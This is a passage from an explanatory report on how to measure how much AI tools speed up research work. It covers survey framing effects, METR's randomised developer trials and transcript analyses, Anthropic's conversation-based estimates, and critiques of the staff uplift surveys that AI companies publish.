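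None of these experiments involved AI, but uplift measures speed, so it has the same relationship to time. For a job that takes 40 hours without AI, the first doubling of speed saves 20 hours, the second saves 10 and the third saves 5. A respondent who feels that the work is going very fast and answers 8x may not have considered that, at that rate, last week's work would have taken about two months without AI. Showing the implied time next to the answer gives them a chance to notice this.

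In all of these problems, the amount of work is fixed, so only the hours or gallons saved matter. But if researchers fill the time they save with more work of equal value, going from 4x to 8x doubles their output. An analyst who wants to know how much research a company can do should therefore report a multiplier, even if respondents find it easier to answer in hours.

### Framing effects in expert forecasts

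Forecasting surveys show that the answer format can matter a lot when people have little experience to draw on. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 US college graduates for the probability that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "a 1-in-X chance", after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million.

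An employee of the institute wrote, in a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the results, that the size of the effect had surprised staff. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. People who see a list of very unlikely events may take it as a hint that their answer should be very small. Asking for a percentage may also hint that the answer shouldn't be below 1%, since most people rarely use percentages that small.

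The institute had also surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both groups answered only in percentages. The employee thought the format would have affected them less than the public, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the experiment with the public did not test it.

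Uplift surveys are unlikely to show effects nearly this large, because AI researchers use the tools every day and few would consider both 1.1x and 1,000x reasonable. But a slider that ends at 10x, or a list of options from "under 2x" to "over 20x", gives respondents similar hints about what is normal.

#### The dispute over three scenarios

The institute launched a regular survey of AI experts in June 2025 and reported on the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would later say each scenario best matched what had happened. The report originally presented the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of that scenario happening.

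Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict an average vote of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, well above 23%. At least one forecaster on the panel said they had misread the question and given a probability. The institute corrected the report to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Nobody knows how many people misread the question, so the institute can't correct the answers.

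The institute chose the complicated wording so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the institute can count the panel's votes. One critic suggested asking for the expert's own probability first and the prediction about the panel second, which would keep the advantages of both questions and show respondents that they are different.

Another objection was that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, as well as household robots that load dishwashers. A respondent who expected less had no lower option. A member of the institute's staff replied that "best match" covers slower progress too, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Even if both points are true, a scale whose bottom option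 is far from zero suggests to respondents that low answers are unusual. An uplift question with fixed options should include "no difference" and "AI slowed me down".

#### Tasks and occupations

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

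An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations surprised AI Impacts. One possible reason is that people imagine a task as something small and separate, like translating a page, and an occupation as everything a person is responsible for at work. People who answered about occupations had also considered several particular jobs first, and thinking about what a surgeon does may make full automation seem further away.

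Uplift surveys can likewise ask about separate tasks or the whole job. A respondent who adds up the gains on separate tasks may think of the parts AI does well and forget the work between them, such as deciding what to do next. A question about the whole job covers that work too, but it is vaguer.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same probability curve either way, but forecasts were later when the question fixed the year. METR's months question fixes the value of the work and its fraction question fixes the time, so the mismatch between the answers may be another example of this effect.

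To find out how format affects answers, a surveyor can give the same people both versions some time apart. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 1,147 people. They answered the same two sets of forecasting questions in the first and fifth surveys of a series, with the formats swapped the second time. They answered three other sets in between, which made it harder to repeat their earlier answers from memory.

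### Anchors, memory and question order

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. People who had watched it spin then estimated what percentage of the members of the United Nations were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. Psychologists call it **anchoring** when an estimate moves towards a number the person has recently seen.

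In an uplift survey, the anchor can be an example in the instructions ("for instance, 3x"), the starting position of a slider or a figure the company has published. Most of these are easy to remove. Indifference questions are harder to fix, because the surveyor has to offer some particular trade, such as staff who work 1.5 times as fast. An opening offer drawn at random still influences people, but the surveyor can compare the answers of those given low and high opening offers and report the difference.

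People can misremember how many hours they worked. John Robinson and colleagues compared the working hours Americans estimated with the hours they recorded in time diaries. People who estimated that they worked 75 hours or more a week had overestimated by about 25 hours on average. Such an error matters less for uplift if it changes the times with and without AI by the same proportion. Someone who remembers ten hours of work as 12, and thinks it would have taken 24 hours without AI instead of 20, still gives the correct uplift of 2x. But if they look up the ten hours in a calendar and guess the 24, the uplift comes out at 2.4x. Accurate records of time with AI are still worth having, but all the remaining error is then in the imagined time without AI.

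The order of questions can change what people think a question means. Norbert Schwarz, Fritz Strack and Hans-Peter Mai asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and with their marriages. The correlation between the answers was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first, probably because people then had their marriage in mind when judging their lives. When the researchers announced both questions together before asking about marriage, the correlation fell to 0.18, apparently because people took the life question to be about the rest of their lives.

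If a survey asks about coding and then about the whole job, some respondents may reuse their coding figure for the whole job, while others may leave coding out because they have already covered it. To prevent both errors, the surveyor can ask about "all of your work, including the coding you have just described". The order of the speed and value questions also matters, because respondents who have just given a speed figure may reuse it for value. It is therefore better to ask about value first, and to reverse the order for a random part of the sample to see whether it affects the answers.

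### Who should answer

Pollsters usually want a large random sample, so that the people who answer resemble those who don't. For uplift, it is arguably better to choose people who know more, but people disagree about who knows more.

METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers (people who study how well a company's staff work) instead of individual researchers and engineers. They are closer to being experts on whether spending on AI tools pays off, and METR expects them to give more grounded and less biased answers about value. They can also compare several people's work, while an individual mostly sees their own. But managers and productivity researchers don't know how long a particular analysis would have taken by hand.

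Redwood Research would prefer the respondents to be employees who are interested in AI forecasting and who definitely understand the differences between the kinds of uplift. It is much more interested in their views than in an unbiased sample. It would also like an outside organisation to run the surveys, using the same method at every AI company. It wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

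A survey by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports this preference. In late 2024, the group asked four researchers at leading AI companies, "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" The median answer was 1.15x, relative to a world without any post-2022 AI models. A member of the project concluded from answers to other questions that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between speeding up researchers' labour and speeding up progress overall. The wording probably contributed, since "productivity" suggests labour and "algorithmic progress" suggests the result.

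The confusion would make the answers too high, because progress also depends on computing power. In Redwood Research's rough model, staff who work 1.15 times as fast speed up algorithmic progress by only 1.15^0.55 = 1.08x. The project's published figure for December 2024 was 1.05x, but it also allowed for AI models from 2023 and relied in part on the forecasters' judgement.

One reader worried that adjusting survey answers after seeing them could hide a real signal, and asked whether the project could fix the adjustment in advance or ask a question that needed none. A project member replied that the adjustment would be smaller if respondents explained their reasoning and the project counted only those who clearly understood the distinction. Counting only those respondents is a good rule if the surveyor judges their understanding without looking at the size of their answers, because otherwise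 the surveyor can use the rule to discard figures that seem hard to believe.

A larger sample does not solve this kind of problem. If half of a company's staff answer about labour and half about progress, surveying 1,000 of them instead of 100 produces a more precise average of two different things. If the survey instead goes to a small group of well-informed employees, those who follow AI forecasting closely may have public positions on how soon AI will automate research, and may have heard each other's estimates. Ten answers from people who read the same blog posts provide less information than ten independent answers.

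Respondents also differ in the work they do. The member of the AI Futures Project predicted that researchers outside the leading companies would report larger speed-ups, because their work depends less on computing power, involves more new projects and sometimes needs less expertise. Even if these researchers understand the question perfectly, their answers shouldn't replace answers from people at those companies.

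Chan and colleagues want companies to survey research staff regularly, with separate questions for coding, running experiments, reviewing literature, analysing data, writing, and checking AI's output. Comparing answers across teams could show, for example, whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on making models more capable. They also suggest asking how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher and how people's daily tasks have changed. Most companies already run staff surveys, so this would take little extra effort.

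Chan and colleagues note that in repeated surveys, people may exaggerate the benefit of tools that are new to them, then understate it once they are used to the tools and expect more. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave out the gain, so reported uplift could stay level while real uplift rises. Asking about a fixed list of task categories, including those nobody does by hand any more, would reduce this problem.

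These proposals are compatible if each group answers questions about what it knows. Researchers and engineers can report their tasks and times. Managers can judge whether a team's output has become more valuable. A small group who have studied the definition of serial labour acceleration will probably estimate it for the whole company better than a random sample would, provided they write down their answers before discussing them.

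### A model questionnaire

The following five items are short enough for staff to answer regularly. Chan and colleagues think the main practical challenge is keeping up response rates and avoiding survey fatigue. Everyone answers items 1 to 4, and only managers and the well-informed group answer item 5.

**Item 1.**

> Using your calendar and work records, list what you did in your last full working week and the hours you spent on each thing. Include meetings, instructing and checking AI, and failed attempts. Would you have done each one without AI: yes, a smaller version, or no?

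Records of how people spent their time are more reliable than their memories. The list also makes respondents think about their whole job before they give estimates, and it identifies work that AI has made quick enough to take on.

**Item 2.**

> Suppose that last month you had no chatbots, coding agents or AI code completion, but that you were used to working without them and could choose different work. How many working days would you have needed to produce work that your team would find as valuable as what you produced in your last 20 working days?

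This question measures value uplift, so it comes before any question about speed. An answer of 30 days means an uplift of 1.5x. The 20 days in the question may anchor respondents, but an answer of 20 means no uplift, so any anchoring will make their estimates more cautious. Asking for days also keeps respondents from confusing the fraction of value that AI adds with the fraction that would remain without it.

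**Item 3.**

> For each thing on your list, how many hours would the same work have taken you without AI? If you could not have done it, write "could not".

The analyst adds up the hours and divides the total by the hours in item 1. This gives uplift on new tasks without anyone having to think in multipliers or percentages. The analyst should leave work marked "could not" out of both totals and report how much time it took.

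**Item 4.**

> Your answers imply that AI made your work 1.5 times as valuable and that last week's work would have taken you three weeks without AI. Is that what you meant? You can change either answer.

The survey software fills in the figures. This item should catch misreadings and arithmetic errors, and it gives people who are thinking only of speed another chance to consider value. The surveyor should also keep the original answers, because some respondents may change one figure just to make it agree with the other.

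**Item 5.**

> Company A has your company's staff, chips and current AI tools. Company B has the same staff and chips but no AI, and everyone there works 1.5 times as fast at everything, without tiring. Which would get more useful research done in the next year?

The software picks the opening speed at random from values such as 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5, then raises or lowers it until the respondent finds the two companies about equal. Comparing two companies is meant to avoid the endowment effect. Before this item, respondents should answer a check question: "If everyone at a company worked twice as fast but had no more chips, would its AI models necessarily improve twice as fast?" The correct answer is no. The surveyor should decide how to treat people who answer yes before seeing any results, and publish the figures with and without them.

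## Timing work with and without AI

Even in a careful questionnaire, people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers can replace some of these guesses with measurements by timing people on similar tasks with and without AI. METR has run two such trials with software developers. The first is the main reason to doubt people's reports of their own speed, and the second shows why these trials have become hard to run.

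### METR's early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything longer than two hours. The trial then had four steps:

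1. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
2. METR assigned each task at random to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", in effect by tossing a coin.
3. The developer did the task and recorded the time, including any changes a reviewer asked for.
4. At the end of the trial, the developer estimated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took.

When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. When METR disallowed AI, developers could not use any generative AI, including code completion.

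The developers described their tasks before the coin toss, so the result could not affect which tasks they chose. Trials that count lines of code lack this protection. When METR's developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour of forecast work, which would have counted as a gain in a trial that measured lines.

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result and offered them money for accurate predictions. Everyone expected AI to save time.

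| | Change in time with AI allowed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

The measurement covers 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On average, the tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but random assignment had given that condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After correcting for this, METR estimates that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

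The slowdown result is now out of date. METR thinks that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI by early 2026. The developers in the study accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They were also experts on large, old projects, where AI could help them least.

### Why the perception gap matters

The perception gap is the difference between the speed-up people report and the one researchers measure on the same work. In this trial, developers reported 1.25x and METR measured 0.84x, so the developers' estimate was about 1.5 times the measured value.

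These developers were in a better position to judge uplift than almost anyone who answers a survey about it. They had recently worked both with and without AI, and had recorded how long each task took. Most survey respondents have not done their current job without AI in months, if ever.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI, and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about how AI would change those times. People can therefore pass a test of estimating task lengths and still give a misleading answer about uplift.

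One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours, and a 19% difference is hard to notice among tasks that vary so much. The developers' average estimate fell only from 24% before the trial to 20% after it, which suggests that they mostly kept their initial belief. If this explanation is right, people should make smaller errors, relative to the size of the effect, when AI makes a task five times faster.

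The work may also have felt quicker because it took less effort. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the AI's work, waiting and doing nothing visible. But enjoyment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people can like a tool without believing it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that 86% were satisfied with it, although around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was only 0.34.

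Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with AI, which would make the misjudgement less relevant to staff at AI companies today. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount to those who hadn't, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. There is therefore little support for this explanation in the trial, although the trial had too few developers to rule it out.

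### How far one small trial can be relied on

The confidence interval allows for chance differences among tasks and developers like those in the trial, but not for other kinds of projects or people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results could range from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown.

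Another trial with the same tools could therefore have found a large speed-up. If the developers in that trial had also estimated that AI saved them 20% of their time, their estimate would have been too low.

In at least one trial, people did underestimate the benefit. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which freelance developers all did one self-contained programming task. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, an uplift of about 2.3x, but they estimated their productivity gain at about 35%. That estimate is too low whether they meant 35% more output (1.35x) or 35% less time (1.54x).

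An analyst therefore can't use the gap in METR's trial to correct other surveys. Dividing the 3x speed figure from METR's 2026 survey by that gap, 1.5, would give 2x, but correcting it for the error in the Copilot trial would raise it to between 4.4x and 5x. METR's trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but it doesn't show how far off other people's estimates are.

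*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that the highest estimates of AI's effect were self-reported and the lowest were independently measured, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. It says that a 50% gain reported by Anthropic's staff and the slowdown in METR's trial differ "by measurement method alone" because the AI models were comparable. But the people, code and tasks also differed. The review itself notes that seemingly contradictory studies often measure different quantities.

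More trials that collect estimates and timings from the same people would provide the best evidence, but few exist. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, which used very short tasks, participants also overestimated how much time AI would save, but they made that forecast before doing the tasks.

Two other studies from 2026 come close to comparing reported and measured speed-ups. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people worked on programming tasks with AI and 14 without, with a 25-minute limit. All ten people who solved everything had AI, and the AI group was more satisfied with its solutions. However, participants rated their own performance, not the effect of AI, so there is no reported speed-up to compare with a measured one. The group without AI was also small, so even if AI had made no difference, there would have been about a one-in-nine chance that all ten came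 from the AI group.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) compared a survey of developers with logs from their code editors. In the survey, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. In the logs, the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for other developers. This is consistent with AI users producing more, but it doesn't show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

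### The repeat in late 2025

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
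| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The estimated effect changed direction from the first trial, but both intervals include zero. METR does not trust the figures and believes the true speed-up was probably higher, mainly because developers were now unwilling to work without AI.

The trial therefore lost some of the people who expected to gain the most. Participants could also choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

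A trial can miss most of the uplift if developers leave out a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and two that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten tasks would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, an uplift of 2.8x. If the developer leaves out the two tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no uplift.

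METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. This probably made developers more reluctant to take part, so not all of the change is evidence that they had come to value AI more. METR notes that the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that minority may matter most for judging what AI can do.

Some developers also did not finish some of the tasks they had submitted when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If people give up on the tasks that are slowest by hand, the average time without AI will be too low. Other developers finished tasks with or without AI but said that the code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, was different, so the trial compared times for different work.

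A developer who gives a task to an agent can work on something else while it runs. Suppose the developer supervises two agents at the same time, and each takes an hour on a separate task. If the developer records an hour for each task, the trial counts two hours instead of one, and the measured uplift is half the true value. Developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

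**Lost practice** probably makes uplift look too high. *Cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers who depend on AI are now much slower without it than engineers used to be. In its hypothetical example, a task that took eight hours by hand in 2024 would take 20 today. If the same task takes four hours with AI, the uplift is 2x compared with an engineer from 2024 and 5x compared with today's engineer working by hand. The 5x figure shows what a company would lose if its AI tools failed tomorrow, but forecasters usually want to know what AI has added, and the 2x figure is closer to that.

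### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published the data from the second trial, and an independent analysis of it estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who seemed to gain the most saved 25%.

The difference between 12% and 5% suggests that developers have some idea of where AI will help, even if they are wrong about how much. But the analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the true difference may be smaller.

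To allow for the missing developers and tasks, the same analysis assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the cases in the data with the largest gains. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%, or 1.25x. The analyst chose assumptions that favoured a high figure, but the result could still be too low because the method can't account for gains larger than those in the data. A task that takes two hours with AI instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far more than any group in the analysis saved. The data can't show how many such tasks developers held back.

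### Comparing two AI models on one task

METR's November 2026 pilot with the fine-tuning script avoided most of these problems by comparing people who used Fable 5 with people who used the older Opus 4.6, rather than with people who had no AI. METR found a speed-up of 1.8x.

People who refuse to work without AI can take part in this design. Everyone gets the same task, so nobody can hold one back. Whether participants have forgotten how to work without AI doesn't matter either. The clock counts only active human time, so people can leave an agent running without adding to their total.

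Counting only active human time suits a company whose researchers are its scarcest resource. It is less suitable if the company is waiting for the result, because an agent that works overnight adds nothing to that count but still delays the project.

The pilot cannot show how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. In principle, researchers could compare each model with the one before it until they reach a model that someone has already compared with unaided work, then multiply the results. But the errors would multiply too. If three comparisons were each 20% too high, the final figure would be 73% too high. All the comparisons would also have to use the same task, or the final figure would combine speed-ups on different tasks.

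A speed-up in reaching a given result also differs from an improvement in the result. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had made the script 50% faster after four hours and 52% faster after eight. A group that reached 52% in 4.4 hours would have a speed-up of 1.8x over the Opus 4.6 group, although the extra two percentage points would be worth very little. The speed-up would probably differ for an easier or harder target on the same task.

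The pilot's task had a clear goal, and participants could measure their progress by running the script. Current models do best on well-specified work like this, so the pilot may overstate how much a better model helps with deciding which experiments to run. Testing several kinds of task would give a more representative figure.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, also on LessWrong, proposes a way to keep a baseline without AI. Researchers would estimate how long each task in a set would have taken an engineer in 2022, then pay present-day engineers to do the tasks with each new AI model. One suggested task, writing a basic program that runs JavaScript code, might take 80 hours by hand. Testing each model on 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000 by the post's estimate, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research.

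The time without AI would still be a guess, so the total uplift could be badly wrong. But the same guess would apply to every model, so comparisons between models would not depend on it. If the 80-hour task really takes 40 hours, and engineers finish it in two hours with one model and one hour with the next, the researchers would report uplifts of 40x and 80x instead of 20x and 40x, but they would still be right that engineers finish twice as fast with the second model.

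### Estimating time from coding transcripts

Researchers can also use records that AI tools already keep. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff, all from January 2026. The staff didn't have to change how they worked, so the analysis avoided the problems of recruiting developers and assigning tasks.

METR measured the time with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person had typed a message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents. To estimate the time without AI, METR had one AI model summarise each transcript and another estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. The ratio of the two times, which METR calls the time savings factor, ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people.

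The window method can miss time people spend reading. Someone who types at 9:02 and 9:07, studies the agent's code, and types again at 9:45 is credited with two windows, or 20 minutes, for about 45 minutes of work. The method can also overcount, since a single short message counts as a whole window. METR checked whether its software could recognise typed messages, but that check does not show how long people were working.

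METR treats the results as a soft upper limit on each person's uplift. Staff used Claude Code on work that suited it, including some that was not worth doing by hand. The AI judge also probably overestimated the time without AI. It tended to mark a task as successful if the person just closed the session, and it assessed each transcript separately, so it could count a task twice if somebody started again in a new session.

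Several METR staff members also estimated their own speed-up for a few days of this work. Every estimate was below the figure METR had calculated from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. The opposite happened in the early-2025 trial. But this doesn't show that the staff underestimated their uplift, because nobody measured how long their tasks would have taken without AI. The staff also knew about the perception gap and may have lowered their estimates because of it.

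The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Running several agents may be a real source of uplift that METR's randomised trials largely missed, because the trials used tasks of two hours or less and timed each one separately. It may also produce more low-value work. The transcripts are not enough to settle this, and seven people from one organisation are too few to show that running more agents caused the higher factor.

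### Anthropic's estimate from 100,000 conversations

METR took its definition of the time savings factor from a larger analysis by Tamkin and McCrory at Anthropic, who sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude. They had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken with AI. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI reduced the time by about 80%, a 5x uplift on those tasks.

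Time savings varied widely between tasks. Checking diagnostic images took 20% less time, while compiling information from reports took about 95% less. In one of the most extreme cases, users took 11 minutes to develop teaching materials that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours without AI.

Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude performed reasonably given that it had seen only the title and description of each task. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and its estimates were too high more often than too low.

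The test provides little evidence about whether the 80% is right. A correlation shows whether Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, and METR's developers could do that but still got the effect of AI backwards. The test also covered only the time people take to do a task, and Anthropic had no similar check on the time people spent with Claude.

That time is probably too short, because the conversations do not show what people did after they closed the chat, such as checking facts or rewriting the text. A 90-minute task with an 80% saving takes 18 minutes. If the user then spends 30 minutes correcting the result, the total is 48 minutes, and the uplift falls from 5x to 1.9x. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller time savings.

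Anthropic then used the estimates to calculate that AI could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years. It sorted the conversations into standard categories of work and applied the time saving in each category to all the time workers spend on it. But people may bring Claude only the parts of a category that suit it, as in METR's example of translation. If a fifth of the work in a category suits Claude and takes 80% less time, the category as a whole takes only 16% less time, an uplift of 1.2x instead of 5x.

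For AI research the figure is weaker still, because the sample covers every kind of work that people bring to a chatbot.

### Which uplift each design measures

A study of time needs a list of tasks, and the way people choose the tasks largely determines which uplift it measures.

| Design | How people choose the tasks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trials | Developers pick them, knowing they may have to work without AI | Roughly uplift on old tasks |
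| METR's fixed-task pilot | The researchers set one task | Speed-up from one AI model to another on that task |
| METR's coding transcripts | Staff pick them, with AI available | Uplift on new tasks, for work with Claude Code only |
| Anthropic's conversations | Users bring whatever they want help with | Uplift on new tasks, for the part of the work done in the chat |

The label for the randomised trials is only approximate. Developers in the second trial had begun to attempt tasks that suited AI agents, which moves the result towards uplift on new tasks. They also held back tasks they would hate to do by hand, which moves it the other way. Some of those missing tasks may have been worth little, in which case leaving them out lowers the speed figure a great deal but omits little value.

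None of these designs measures value uplift, because measuring it requires that people be free to choose different work when they have no AI. One of METR's options for future studies comes closer, because it would assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI for the whole study. If the study lasted several months and developers chose their own tasks, managers who did not know who had used AI could judge whose work was more valuable.

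METR expects this design to make recruitment even harder, since anyone who joins might lose access to AI for the whole study. The design would also be less precise. With 57 developers, METR would be comparing two groups of fewer than 30 people each, and differences in skill between the groups could easily hide the effect of AI. A company could reduce this problem by having each person work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order, but it would lose output during the periods without AI.

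## Judging the staff surveys AI companies publish

People outside an AI company cannot measure how quickly its staff work, so they have to judge whatever surveys it publishes. Anthropic has released uplift figures for several generations of its models, mostly in system cards, the documents AI companies publish with new models to describe their abilities and risks. The figures have risen steeply, but the survey question, the choice of respondents and the type of average have also changed.

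| When | Models in use | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | Mean 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff in a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.52x |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median and geometric mean about 4x |
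| Autumn 2026 | Internal models | Staff, informally | About 12x |

Anthropic gave the first three results as percentage gains, so the 2.52x for Opus 4.6 appears in its system card as 152%.

### The 2025 staff study

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and published its questions, which makes this study easier to judge than the later polls. In the *Claude at Work Survey*, staff were asked "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" They could choose "I get less done than before", "No significant change" or one of six ranges of gain, from 0–20% more done in the same time to over 100% more. The average reported gain was 50%.

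The options allow for a loss or no change, but they group all gains above 2x into one top option, which about 14% of respondents chose. Suppose an analyst counts each of those answers as a 110% gain, but these respondents would have written 300% on average if asked for a figure. The overall average would then be too low by 0.14 × 190 ≈ 27 percentage points.

The wording does not separate speed from value, but answers to another question help estimate how much this matters. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work nobody would have done otherwise, such as data dashboards and extra documentation. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so these additional tasks made up roughly 0.59 × 0.27 = 16% of everything they did. The gain in useful output would be 1.5x if those tasks were worth as much as other work, and about 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26x if they were worth nothing.

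Anthropic also asked staff to recall their productivity a year earlier. The average reported gain had risen from 20% to 50%, which Anthropic describes as a 2–3x increase. The gain grew 2.5 times, but output per person rose only from 1.2x to 1.5x, an increase of 25%. The question about the past covered "Claude/other AI tools", while the one about the present covered only Claude.

Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts in internal chat channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people in 20 teams whom Anthropic messaged directly. People with strong views are more likely to answer an open post, so comparing the two groups' estimates would show whether this raised the average. Respondents also had to give their names, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led them to exaggerate Claude's benefits.

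In METR's early-2025 trial, developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. In response, Anthropic pointed out that AI did badly in that trial on the kinds of task its own staff said they kept for themselves, and suggested that its staff had learned what to delegate. This could explain why Anthropic's staff gained more than METR's developers, but it doesn't show that those staff can estimate the gain. METR's developers were also free to work without AI on any task, and they still thought it had helped.

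### Two polls of fewer than 20 people

For its survey on Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work and took notes before estimating their uplift. Most surveys ask for far less preparation. The median estimate was a 100% gain, and the mean was 220%.

Anthropic used these estimates as safety evidence. It would rule out a dangerous level of research ability if fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job and the median "productivity boost" was below 3x. Participants gave their answers as percentages, so the 3x threshold could mean a gain of 200% or 300%. The actual median of 100% was below both figures, but a median of 250% would have met the condition under only one reading.

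Most participants said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than lose Claude Code, the tool they ran it in. Anthropic concluded that the tool contributed more to the uplift than the model. But participants who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have kept using Claude Code with an older model. They were choosing between a slightly worse agent and no agent, so their answers are weak evidence of how much the tool and the model each contribute.

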